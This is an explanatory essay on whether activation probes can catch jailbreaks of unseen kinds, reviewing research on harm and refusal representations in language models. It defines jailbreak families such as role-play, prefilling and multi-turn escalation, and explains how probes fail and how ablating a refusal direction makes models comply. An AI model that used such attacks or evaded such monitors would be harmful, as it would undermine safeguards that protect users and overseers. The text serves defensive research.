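# Does harmful output require a readable internal representation of harm?

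## What a probe reads, and when it can read it

Companies that offer large language models as chatbots train them to refuse requests for dangerous help. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to help anyway. One way to catch jailbreaks is to examine the numbers a model computes while processing text. Some researchers argue that a model cannot produce harmful output without an internal representation of harm (the necessity claim). They conclude that a detector that reads the right numbers while the model answers should catch even kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the detector's training data. Whether they are right depends partly on what these numbers are and when a detector can read them.

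### Tokens, layers and activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of the studies below, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

The model keeps a running vector for each token and updates it at every layer. Researchers call this the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel, in which every component of a layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while other components work on one token's vector alone. The resulting vectors, one for each token at each layer, are the activations. For a hundred-token answer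 from Llama-3.1-8B, they contain about 13 million numbers.

After its final layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out this step in full. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds, and in each round the newest vector can draw on the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

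An attention head at a given position takes in only that position and the ones before it, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes, so nothing in the answer can alter the activations on the prompt. Any information those activations hold about the answer is at best a forecast. Activations on the answer's tokens can carry information about both the prompt and the part of the answer already written. This difference is much of the reason to probe activations on the answer.

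### A probe is a weighted sum

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The linear kind computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Multiply each number in h by its weight, add up the products, add b. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text. Developers like probes because the model has already done the expensive part. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, put a probe on all layers of a mid-sized open model at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model as the checker takes about 8 billion.

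The weights usually come from logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the scores separate labelled examples as well as possible. A cruder method needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation over harmless texts from the average over harmful texts and scales the result to length 1. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes this difference-of-means direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The result is called a harmfulness direction, and it is separate from the refusal direction, which controls whether the model declines to answer.

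For example, suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two harmful texts have activations (5, 4) and (7, 2), with mean (6, 3), and two harmless texts have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), with mean (2, 0). The difference between the means is (4, 3), which has length 5, so w = (0.8, 0.6). Setting b = −4.1 gives the point halfway between the means a score of zero, so zero can serve as the threshold. The harmful texts then score 2.3 and 2.7, and the harmless texts score −2.7 and −2.3.

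A jailbreak at (4, 0) scores −0.9, so the probe misses it. Lowering the threshold to −1 would catch it, but would also flag a harmless question about the history of poisons at (5, −1), which scores −0.7. A second jailbreak, at (−1, 4), is as far from the average harmless text as the average harmful text is. It still scores −2.5, the same as the average harmless text, because it differs from that text only in a direction to which w gives no weight. No threshold can separate the two, but a probe with different weights would detect the jailbreak.

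When a probe's score is low, the information may be missing from the activations, or it may be present in a form that the probe does not detect. We cannot determine which from the score alone.

### Families of jailbreak

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work in the same way. Chua and colleagues study one example from each of three families. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character who is supposedly free of the model's restrictions. In semantic rewriting, the attacker rewords the request until the model complies. In code framing, the attacker presents the request as a programming task.

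In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes a compliant opening for the model's reply, and the model continues from there. This definition comes from *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026). Errors in the evaluation code have since invalidated the paper's experimental results, but the definition does not depend on them. In gradual multi-turn escalation, the conversation starts with innocent or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious several messages later.

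The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgment. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tests detectors on twelve families, but three of them use the same persuasion technique and differ only in which language model does the paraphrasing.

### Where on the timeline a detector reads

A prompt-stage detector reads activations on the user's input, before any answer exists. An output-stage detector reads activations on the answer's tokens as the model writes them. The chat software inserts a short sequence of formatting tokens between the input and the answer to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

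A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which token it reads. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise malicious prompts, and compared reading at the end of the user's message with reading four tokens later, at the end of the formatting. Reading at the later position cut accuracy from 71% to 29% on a collection of attacks hidden in emails, but raised it from 43% to 65% on a collection of plainly harmful requests.

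| Order in time | Text at this point | Stage | Example of a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's message | Prompt | A probe that averages over every token of the message |
| 2 | Last token of the message | Prompt | Fomin's main probe; the harmfulness direction of Chua and colleagues |
| 3 | Formatting tokens before the reply | Prompt | The refusal direction of Chua and colleagues |
| 4 | Opening of the answer, including any prefilled words | Output | An average over the first 32 tokens, in Chua and colleagues |
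| 5 | The rest of the answer | Output | A score at every token, in Cunningham and colleagues |

Prefilled words are in row 4 even though the model did not write them, so a detector that stops at row 2 gets no information about them. In a long conversation the sequence repeats, and in each new round the model also attends to its earlier answers.

Anthropic's system assesses the prompt first and then keeps scoring as the answer grows. Scoring token by token raises a question of timing that a single verdict on a prompt does not. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) defines useful terms for this, although it studies text that falls into endless repetition rather than harmful text. A position is flagged when its score reaches the threshold, the first alarm is the first flagged position, and the onset is the token where the failure begins. A detector can classify every finished answer correctly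 and still raise its first alarm long after the onset, when the user has already read the harmful part. It can also cut off a harmless answer because of one stray high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 neighbouring tokens in training and use a similar running average in operation.

### Measuring a detector

The most common summary of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the toy example, with the jailbreak at (4, 0) among the harmful texts and the question about poisons among the harmless ones, there are nine harmful–harmless pairs. The probe ranks eight of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.89.

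AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag a third of ordinary users, but a deployed detector has only one threshold. Recall at a fixed false positive rate describes that situation better. It is the share of attacks the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag, for example, 1% of harmless inputs. In the toy example, the probe catches two out of three harmful texts when no false alarms are allowed.

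With real models, a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many attacks at a low false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe for Llama-3 on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and tested it on their twelve jailbreak families. Its mean AUROC was 0.938, but it caught an average of 41.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 68.3% at 5%. A small change in the false positive rate can greatly change the share of attacks caught. Another detector in the same study, running on Llama-2, caught 11.4% of one family at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%.

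Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a detector with 41.6% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 416 of the 1,000 attacks in a million prompts and raise 9,990 false alarms. A threshold's false positive rate also changes when the traffic changes. When Tehabsim and colleagues tuned one detector to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

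Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer from the model. It can't be inferred from recall, because a detector can miss an attack that would have failed anyway. Cunningham and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the answer is harmful and the detector never fires while the model writes it. Their best probe, set to refuse 0.1% of a large sample of real chatbot conversations, left an attack success rate of about 1.4% on jailbreak attempts by human testers. Such figures depend on what is judged harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful and found that 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore use recall to measure how many attack prompts a detector catches, and don't claim to show how much harm it would prevent.

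### Why a held-out family is the harder test

The relevant test of the necessity claim removes a whole family of attacks from training and measures the probe's recall on that family alone. The threshold must also come from the remaining data, as it does in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which holds out each of eleven sources of jailbreaks in turn. The usual classifier test, which shuffles all the examples, trains on most and tests on the rest, is close to useless for this claim. If role-play attacks appear on both sides of the split, a probe can do well by detecting features of role-play, and we can infer very little from its score about how it would handle a new kind of jailbreak.

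Fomin measured how much a shuffled split inflates a probe's score. On 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 in all, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 with shuffled data and 0.912 when the test collection was absent from training. Most collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could usually label a prompt correctly by recognising its source, and a second classifier identified the source from the same activations 89.1% of the time. It is plausible but not proven that source recognition explains the gap. In a companion analysis, removing the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts barely changed the result, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

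A probe meant to detect harm can learn to detect something else. An early-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, so it mostly detected subject matter or style.

Holding out one collection is a milder test than holding out a whole category, because other collections of the same kind stay in training. When Fomin removed whole categories, accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Accuracy on jailbreaks only fell from 70.8% to 69.8%, perhaps because the two jailbreak collections had little in common. Accuracy can also depend heavily on which collection is held out. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), which repeats the exercise with 29 collections, accuracy varied between held-out collections with a standard deviation of 25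 to 30 percentage points, compared with about 1 point across shuffled splits. A large drop is not inevitable. A detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught 99.98% of attacks from families it had not trained on, though those attacks try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, which is a narrower target than harm in general.

The size of the drop also depends on the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes prompt-stage probes trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 13.69% of plain requests and 70.48% of the same requests wrapped in published jailbreaks that were absent from training. A more elaborate probe on the same model, which uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, missed 8.58%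 of the plain requests and only 2.41% of the wrapped ones, with slightly fewer false alarms on short everyday prompts. The simple probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the activations lacked the information.

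## The argument that harmful output must leave an internal trace

### Where the argument comes from

An attacker can ask for a dangerous recipe in many ways, but the recipe varies much less. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a defence on this difference in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They claim that the representation a model uses to generate a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that elicits the output. If they are right, a defender only has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, rather than anticipate every input that could elicit them.

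They add that an attacker has to keep the model producing the harmful answer at every token. Each token gives the defender another chance to stop the answer, whereas a detector that reads only the prompt gets one chance.

Zou and colleagues use the claim mainly to motivate representation rerouting, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful answers move away from their original values. They also built a detector for harmful output, using probes trained on the activations of every token in a set of harmful and harmless answers. The detector stopped any new answer at the first token it flagged. They attribute the probes' robustness to monitoring the whole answer, but warn that the attackers in their tests didn't know about the probes or tune attacks against them. They also restrict their claims to single-turn conversations and to information that a model should never produce.

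Zou and colleagues state the claim of attack independence in one sentence and do not derive it. They support it indirectly, by showing that rerouting worked against attacks that were absent from training.

An earlier paper, *Representation Engineering* (2023), makes a similar claim about prompts. It extracts a harmfulness direction for Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot model, from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The direction classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when either of two jailbreaks accompanied them. Yet Vicuna refused only 65% of harmful instructions under one jailbreak and 16% under the other. The paper concludes that a failure to detect harm does not explain why Vicuna complied. The experiment covered only one model and two jailbreaks, but it suggested that a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

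Later work mostly makes weaker claims. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), activation monitors can in many cases be harder to bypass than text filters because they are coupled to the model's understanding of the response it is producing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* similarly says that internal states capture the model's understanding of the input and output so far, and are much harder to manipulate than the final output. Anthropic still doesn't rely on its probe alone, and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. Tehabsim and colleagues write only that activations may retain information about malicious intent after an attacker rewords a prompt. All of these claims allow for exceptions, but a single harmful answer written without any internal recognition of harm would refute the claim that such recognition is necessary.

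### Four premises

The full argument has four premises:

1. To write harmful text, a model must represent its content.
2. That representation includes recognition of harm.
3. The recognition has the same form whichever attack elicited the text.
4. A detector trained on known cases can find it at a usable false positive rate.

If all four are true, an output-stage detector trained on some attack families should also catch the others.

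Premise 1 is nearly true by construction. A model computes next-token probabilities from its activations, so if it is about to write the name of a chemical, something in the activations must make that name likely. This guarantees only that the activations contain information about the next token. A model that copies out a passage may need to track little more than its place in the passage. Premise 1 would be false if a powerful detector, trained on plenty of examples, could predict the next word from the activations of a model writing harmful text but couldn't recover the subject of the text.

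Premise 2 is much less certain. A toxicology textbook and a poisoner's manual can contain the same facts about the same substance. To write the manual, a model needs content representation, which is information in its activations about what the text says. It isn't obvious that the model also needs harm recognition, which is information in its activations that distinguishes harmful content from similar harmless content.

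Researchers disagree about this argument partly because they interpret the behaviour of jailbroken models differently. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models occasionally add a disclaimer after a harmful answer. They infer that the models recognise the harm while writing, but that the drive for fluent continuation overrides this recognition. *Align in Depth* (2025) observes that a model becomes much more likely to produce harmful content after its first few harmful tokens, and concludes that the model fails to recognise its own output as harmful. Neither inference is secure, since a model could add a disclaimer just because similar texts in its training data end with one, and it could continue a harmful answer despite recognising the harm.

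In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues interrupt an answer, append the words "Note that this is", and measure the probability the model assigns to the continuation "illegal and unethical". In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the highest probability at any point in the answer separated harmful from harmless answers better than a single check at the end. But the appended words invite a judgment, so the test is good evidence that the model can recognise harm when prompted, and weaker evidence that its activations already represented the harm while it was writing.

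A better test of premise 2 would train a flexible detector on many pairs of harmful and harmless answers, matched in subject, wording and format. Suppose the detector does no better than chance on activations recorded while the model writes the answers, but does well on activations recorded when someone asks the same model whether the texts are harmful. Then the detector is strong enough to find harm recognition, and the model probably did not recognize the harm while writing.

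A detector can also seem to read harm recognition when it actually tracks the model's inclination to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, split a detector's score into two parts plus an error term:

score = a·J + c·P + error

J is a judgment of how harmful the request is, and P reflects how likely the model is to refuse. Suppose J is 0.9 and a jailbreak cuts P from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing J. If the weight on J is a = 0.2 and the weight on P is c = 0.8, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.26. If a = 0.8 and c = 0.2, it only falls to 0.74. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector that relies mostly on P misses the jailbreak because the jailbreak made refusal less likely. Mishra and colleagues study prompts, but a detector that reads answers could have the same problem.

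Some detectors do not need premise 2. If a company wants to block all instructions for making nerve agents, regardless of who asks and why, the detector needs to identify only the subject and the fact that the text gives instructions. A representation of the content is enough for that, so a detector with a narrow target could do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks even if the necessity claim were false. Zou and colleagues have a similar case in mind when they restrict their claims to content that a model should never produce.

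Premise 3 can't be true in its strictest form. Activations on the answer also reflect the jailbreak, so two attacks that elicit identical answers will usually produce different activations. This doesn't defeat the argument unless the differences lower the detector's score too much.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average harmful text, at (6, 3), scores 2.5. An attack that shifts this activation by (−3, 4) leaves the score at 2.5, because the probe gives no weight to that direction. A shift of the same length by (−4, −3) lowers the score to −2.5, so the probe misses the text.

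Different attacks also elicit different words. If a request is framed as a programming task, the model may answer with a program, so a defender who wants to cover a set of outputs has to cover their forms as well as their subjects.

Context can also help a detector. Anthropic found that some answers look harmless alone but are easier to identify as harmful when read with the prompt, and it replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both. A probe that reads only the answer's activations can still get some of this context, because those activations carry information from the prompt. But they can also carry the wording of the attack. The detector needs activations that preserve what the prompt reveals about the answer, and its score should change little when the attacker words the request differently. It's unclear why a model would keep the prompt's meaning separate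 from its wording, since next-token prediction doesn't obviously require it.

To test premise 3, a researcher could hold out one attack family and train two detectors, one on all the other families and one on examples from the held-out family that are not used for testing. If only the second detector catches the test attacks when both have the same false positive rate, then harm recognition is present but takes a different form, and premise 3 is false. If both detectors fail, premise 2 is more likely to be the problem.

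This comparison needs harmless requests in the same attack format, because otherwise the detector may learn to recognise the format. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, hypothesise that adversarial prompts produce distinctive patterns in a model's activations, and look for them in models with and without safety training. Their hypothesis is about traces of the attack rather than the traces of harm described in premise 3.

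Premise 4 can fail even if the other three hold, because harmless text may score almost as high as harmful text. In one example from *Representation Engineering*, an indicator of immorality computed from a model's activations also became active on the words "use the gun" in a benign output, possibly because the phrase is strongly associated with immoral acts.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of an answer, because any token can get a stray high score. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, 26% of 300-token answers would trigger at least one alarm. Scores on neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a developer still has to choose the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for whole answers.

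The acceptable false positive rate depends on the application. Zou and colleagues set their probes' thresholds to roughly match the rerouted model's rate of refusing harmless conversations. Refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.6% for Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B, which is far too high for a large commercial service. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study of prompt-stage detectors, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

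Premise 4 would be false if every detector trained on known cases had to flag an unacceptable share of harmless answers to catch most harmful ones, even when the harmful answers came from familiar attacks. If the problem appeared only with unfamiliar attacks, premise 3 would be the first to doubt.

### One detector or many

The claim that harmful output leaves a detectable trace can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, one fixed detector fires on every harmful output. On the weak reading, every harmful output has some detector that would fire on it, possibly a different one each time.

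The weak reading doesn't imply the strong one. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and harmless answers have the activation (0, 0). Role-play attacks elicit harmful answers at (2, 0), and code framing elicits harmful answers at (−2, 0). If x is the first number in the activation, a probe that flags x > 1 catches the role-play answers, and a probe that flags x < −1 catches the code answers. Neither flags the harmless answers, so the weak reading is true. But no single linear probe can catch both kinds of harmful answer without also flagging the harmless ones. The point (0, 0) is halfway between the two harmful points, so its score is the average of theirs. If both of their scores are above the threshold, its score is too.

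A developer who knows about both families can run both probes and flag any answer that triggers either. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) extends this idea to 16 probes at the same layer. Training assigns each token of a harmful answer to one probe that must detect it, while tokens of harmless answers must trigger none of the 16. Together, the probes form a single fixed detector that can separate cases one linear probe cannot.

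But suppose a third attack family appears, with harmful answers at (0, 2). Both of the developer's probes score these answers −1 and miss them. A probe that reads the second number would catch them, but the developer had no reason to build one before seeing the new family. Adding probes in advance also increases false alarms. Sixteen probes that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless answers could together flag up to 1.6%.

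The weak reading is almost trivial. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can separate any one of them from 4,096 others unless the points are arranged in an unusual way. Someone who has already seen a harmful answer can therefore almost always construct a probe that flags it and none of a few thousand harmless ones. They could do the same for a harmless answer, such as a pancake recipe, so the existence of such a probe isn't evidence of harm recognition.

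The strong reading can also become trivial if the detector can be arbitrarily complex. Such a detector could reconstruct the text from the activations and use a second language model to judge it. This might work very well, but the harm recognition would happen in the second model. The interesting claim is that a fairly simple detector, fixed before a new attack family appears, will catch that family at a usable false positive rate. Premise 3 makes this plausible. If harm recognition had the same form in every family, the role-play and code answers in the example would lie on the same side of the harmless ones, and one probe could catch both.

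### Cause and by-product

Even if a model recognises harm whenever it gives a harmful answer, that recognition may not help produce the answer. The model may recognise harm in the words it has already written, just as it would in someone else's text. The recognition is a cause of the answer only if it affects which tokens the model writes.

Which of these is more plausible may depend on the request. If someone asks a model for the most damaging of several options, the model has to compare them by the damage they would do, so information about harm plausibly helps determine the answer. But explaining a chemical procedure may require only information about the chemistry.

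A detector works whether or not the model's recognition of harm causes its output. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for content and one for harm, and its value is (3, 1). The model scores a candidate next word as 2 × content + 0 × harm, which gives 6. A probe that reads the harm number gets 1 and fires, so the software can stop the answer. If we instead set the harm number to zero and let the model continue, the word's score is still 6 and the model is just as likely to write it. Changing harm recognition can prevent harmful output only if the recognition is a cause of that output.

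A detector that relies on the model recognizing harm in text it has already written can't fire until the harmful part has begun. Recognition may be detectable earlier if it is a cause of the harmful output rather than a by-product.

Mitra interprets a probe on the answer as detecting whether the model is committed to producing harmful content, which would be closer to a cause. This is only a hypothesis, since errors invalidated the experiments. The recognition that Zhao and colleagues describe seems more like a by-product, because it doesn't prevent the harmful text. But recognition that is a by-product of harmful sentences can still cause later text, such as a disclaimer.

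If recognition is purely a by-product, a detector may not need the original activations. The developer could give the finished text back to the model and read the activations from this second pass. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) test this idea on other behaviours. Their monitors predict whether a model changed its answer because of a user's hint or because of an instruction planted in data from a tool. They trained some monitors on the original run and others on altered versions of it, including a paraphrase and a version with the same words put in a single message.

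Across four models, the average AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 for monitors trained on the original run and between 0.95 and 0.97 for those trained on the single-message version. The original run's advantage over the best altered version was at most 0.014, although it could be larger on examples where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. These monitors are small trained additions to the model and are more flexible than a linear probe, so the result may not hold for simple probes.

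Oldfield and colleagues did not test harmful answers. Their monitors had to predict why a model gave a particular answer, which the text often doesn't reveal. Harm is usually visible in the text, so a second pass might lose even less when detecting harm. A second pass would also let the developer leave out the jailbreak and show the model only the answer. Two attacks that elicited the same words would then produce identical activations, and premise 3 would be true by construction for those words. But the detector would lose the context that makes some answers recognisable as harmful.

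## Writing about harm, recognising harm and refusing

Suppose a model describes the same dangerous procedure in a safety manual for factory workers, in a thriller, and in an answer to someone who wants to hurt people. To write any of these texts, the model needs content representation, which here means information about the materials and what happens when someone combines them. This information could be almost identical in all three cases.

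Harm recognition is information that distinguishes the answer to the attacker from the manual. Information that the procedure is dangerous is not enough, because the manual probably describes the danger more explicitly than the answer does. A probe that responds to danger could therefore score the manual higher.

The thriller is harder to classify. If the character's method is vague, the scene is harmless, but if a reader could follow it, the scene may be about as harmful as the attacker's answer. Whoever labels the training data has to decide how much detail makes a scene harmful, and the probe can only learn the threshold they choose.

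The tendency to refuse is information that affects whether the model declines. It usually accompanies harm recognition, but a model can refuse a harmless question because of one alarming word, and a jailbroken model can answer a request it would normally refuse. The table shows what an ideal probe for each property would score.

| Request | Content probe | Harm recognition probe | Refusal probe |
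|---|---|---|---|
| Safety manual | High | Low | Low |
| Thriller with a vague method | High | Low | Varies by model |
| Attacker's plain request | High | High | High |
| Attacker's request in a successful jailbreak | High | High, if the model still recognises the harm | Low |
| How to "kill the lights" in a room | Low | Low | Sometimes high |

A developer who trains and tests a probe only on attackers' plain requests and everyday questions cannot tell which property it detects, because a probe for any of the three properties would do well.

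### What it takes to represent something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

A probe can establish the first criterion. If half of a set of texts are harmful, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the label of any one text. Suppose a probe's average loss on new texts (cross-entropy, a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are) is 0.2 bits. Then

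information ≥ initial uncertainty − probe's loss = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits

This is a lower bound because a better probe might extract more.

To test the second criterion, a researcher removes information about the property from the activations and checks whether the model's output gets worse. The edit should leave everything else intact, which is hard to do. In Harding's example, a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about a man with children. If a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular and the model then picks the wrong verb form, the model seems to have been using that information. But the edit may also have damaged information about which noun is the subject. Similarly, an edit meant to remove harm recognition could also remove some of the information about chemistry, and then a worse answer would not show that the model was using harm recognition.

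The third criterion distinguishes misrepresenting harm from not representing it. If the activations carry no information about harm, the model doesn't represent it. If they normally track harm, but the rest of the model uses them as a signal that a particular harmful text is harmless, the model misrepresents that text.

If a model can mistake harmful text for harmless text, it could presumably make the same mistake while writing harmful text. This is a problem for the necessity claim, and a defender would have to explain why the mistake never happens during writing.

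Philosophers disagree about these criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still enable success at a task. It also objects that Harding's account is less general because it makes representation relative to a task. For harm, though, this relativity is useful, since a model might use information about harm when judging a text but not when writing one.

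### What a successful probe shows

Researchers used probes to study grammar long before they used them to detect jailbreaks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems they found. One is that a probe may score highly because of what it has memorised rather than what the model represents.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. The activations came from ELMo, an early language model. A probe with one hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also learned the random labels with 92.8% accuracy. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, so the linear probe's success is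 much better evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this control as unnatural because it always gives a word the same label, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Belinkov adds that it's unclear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences. This matters here because harm is usually a property of a whole text.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to activations from a model's written reasoning. Its probes could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning, so one control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each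 position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B.

A similar control for harm could assign each collection a random label, shared by all its texts. A probe that learned these labels well would be able to tell the collections apart, as Fomin's second classifier did. Shuffling the real labels within each collection would then test whether a probe also separates harmful from harmless texts in the same collection. This second test requires collections that contain both, and most of Fomin's did not.

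Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the first of Harding's criteria is met. Developers train the probe separately from the model, so its success is no evidence that the model's predictions depend on the property. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights. He also describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value for a grammatical property, so the model had no reason to learn it. A probe could still predict the property from the model's activations.

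Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds in it, in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until the newest probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

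Elazar and colleagues found that a linear probe on BERT could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for guessing the most common label. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Another probe identified broad parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions only cut it to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy.

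In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, so BERT may make slight use of it. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, and later parts of the model might use the same information in another form. Still, the experiment shows that a property can be easy to read from activations and have almost no effect on the model's output, and this could be true of harm recognition.

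### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that models clearly use in refusing requests. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean activation on 128 harmful ones, at each layer and each formatting token before the reply. Each layer and token gave one candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much.

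Removing the direction from the activations made the models far less likely to refuse harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed when Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, which suggests that the edit left most other information intact. The direction therefore probably meets Harding's second criterion for the task of deciding whether to refuse.

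It's less clear what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages mixes harm with refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

The models wrote harmful text after the direction was removed. If the direction contained all of their harm recognition, they wrote that text without recognising the harm, and the necessity claim is false. If it only controlled refusal, the experiment isn't evidence against the claim.

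Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 finding that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals given because the model lacks a capability or the request is unclear. The directions differ, but adding any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

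### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve the ambiguity. They are a different team from the one that studied disclaimers in jailbroken models. In the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last formatting token before the reply.

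They chose these positions after noticing that the formatting tokens affect refusal. When they deleted the formatting tokens that follow a harmful instruction, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. The models seem to compute the refusal partly at the formatting tokens, after processing the whole request.

At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused, and those of harmless instructions that it accepted. They then scored other instructions with

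s = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. An instruction with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.2 and counts as closer to the harmful group.

The informative cases are those where a model refuses a harmless question or accepts a harmful request. For example, Llama-3 refused "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about financial trading. At the last token of the instruction, activations for refused harmless questions were on average closer to the harmless group, and those for accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful group. At the last formatting token, activations instead grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama-2 this happened only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring positions, but both kinds of error grouped by harmfulness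 in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

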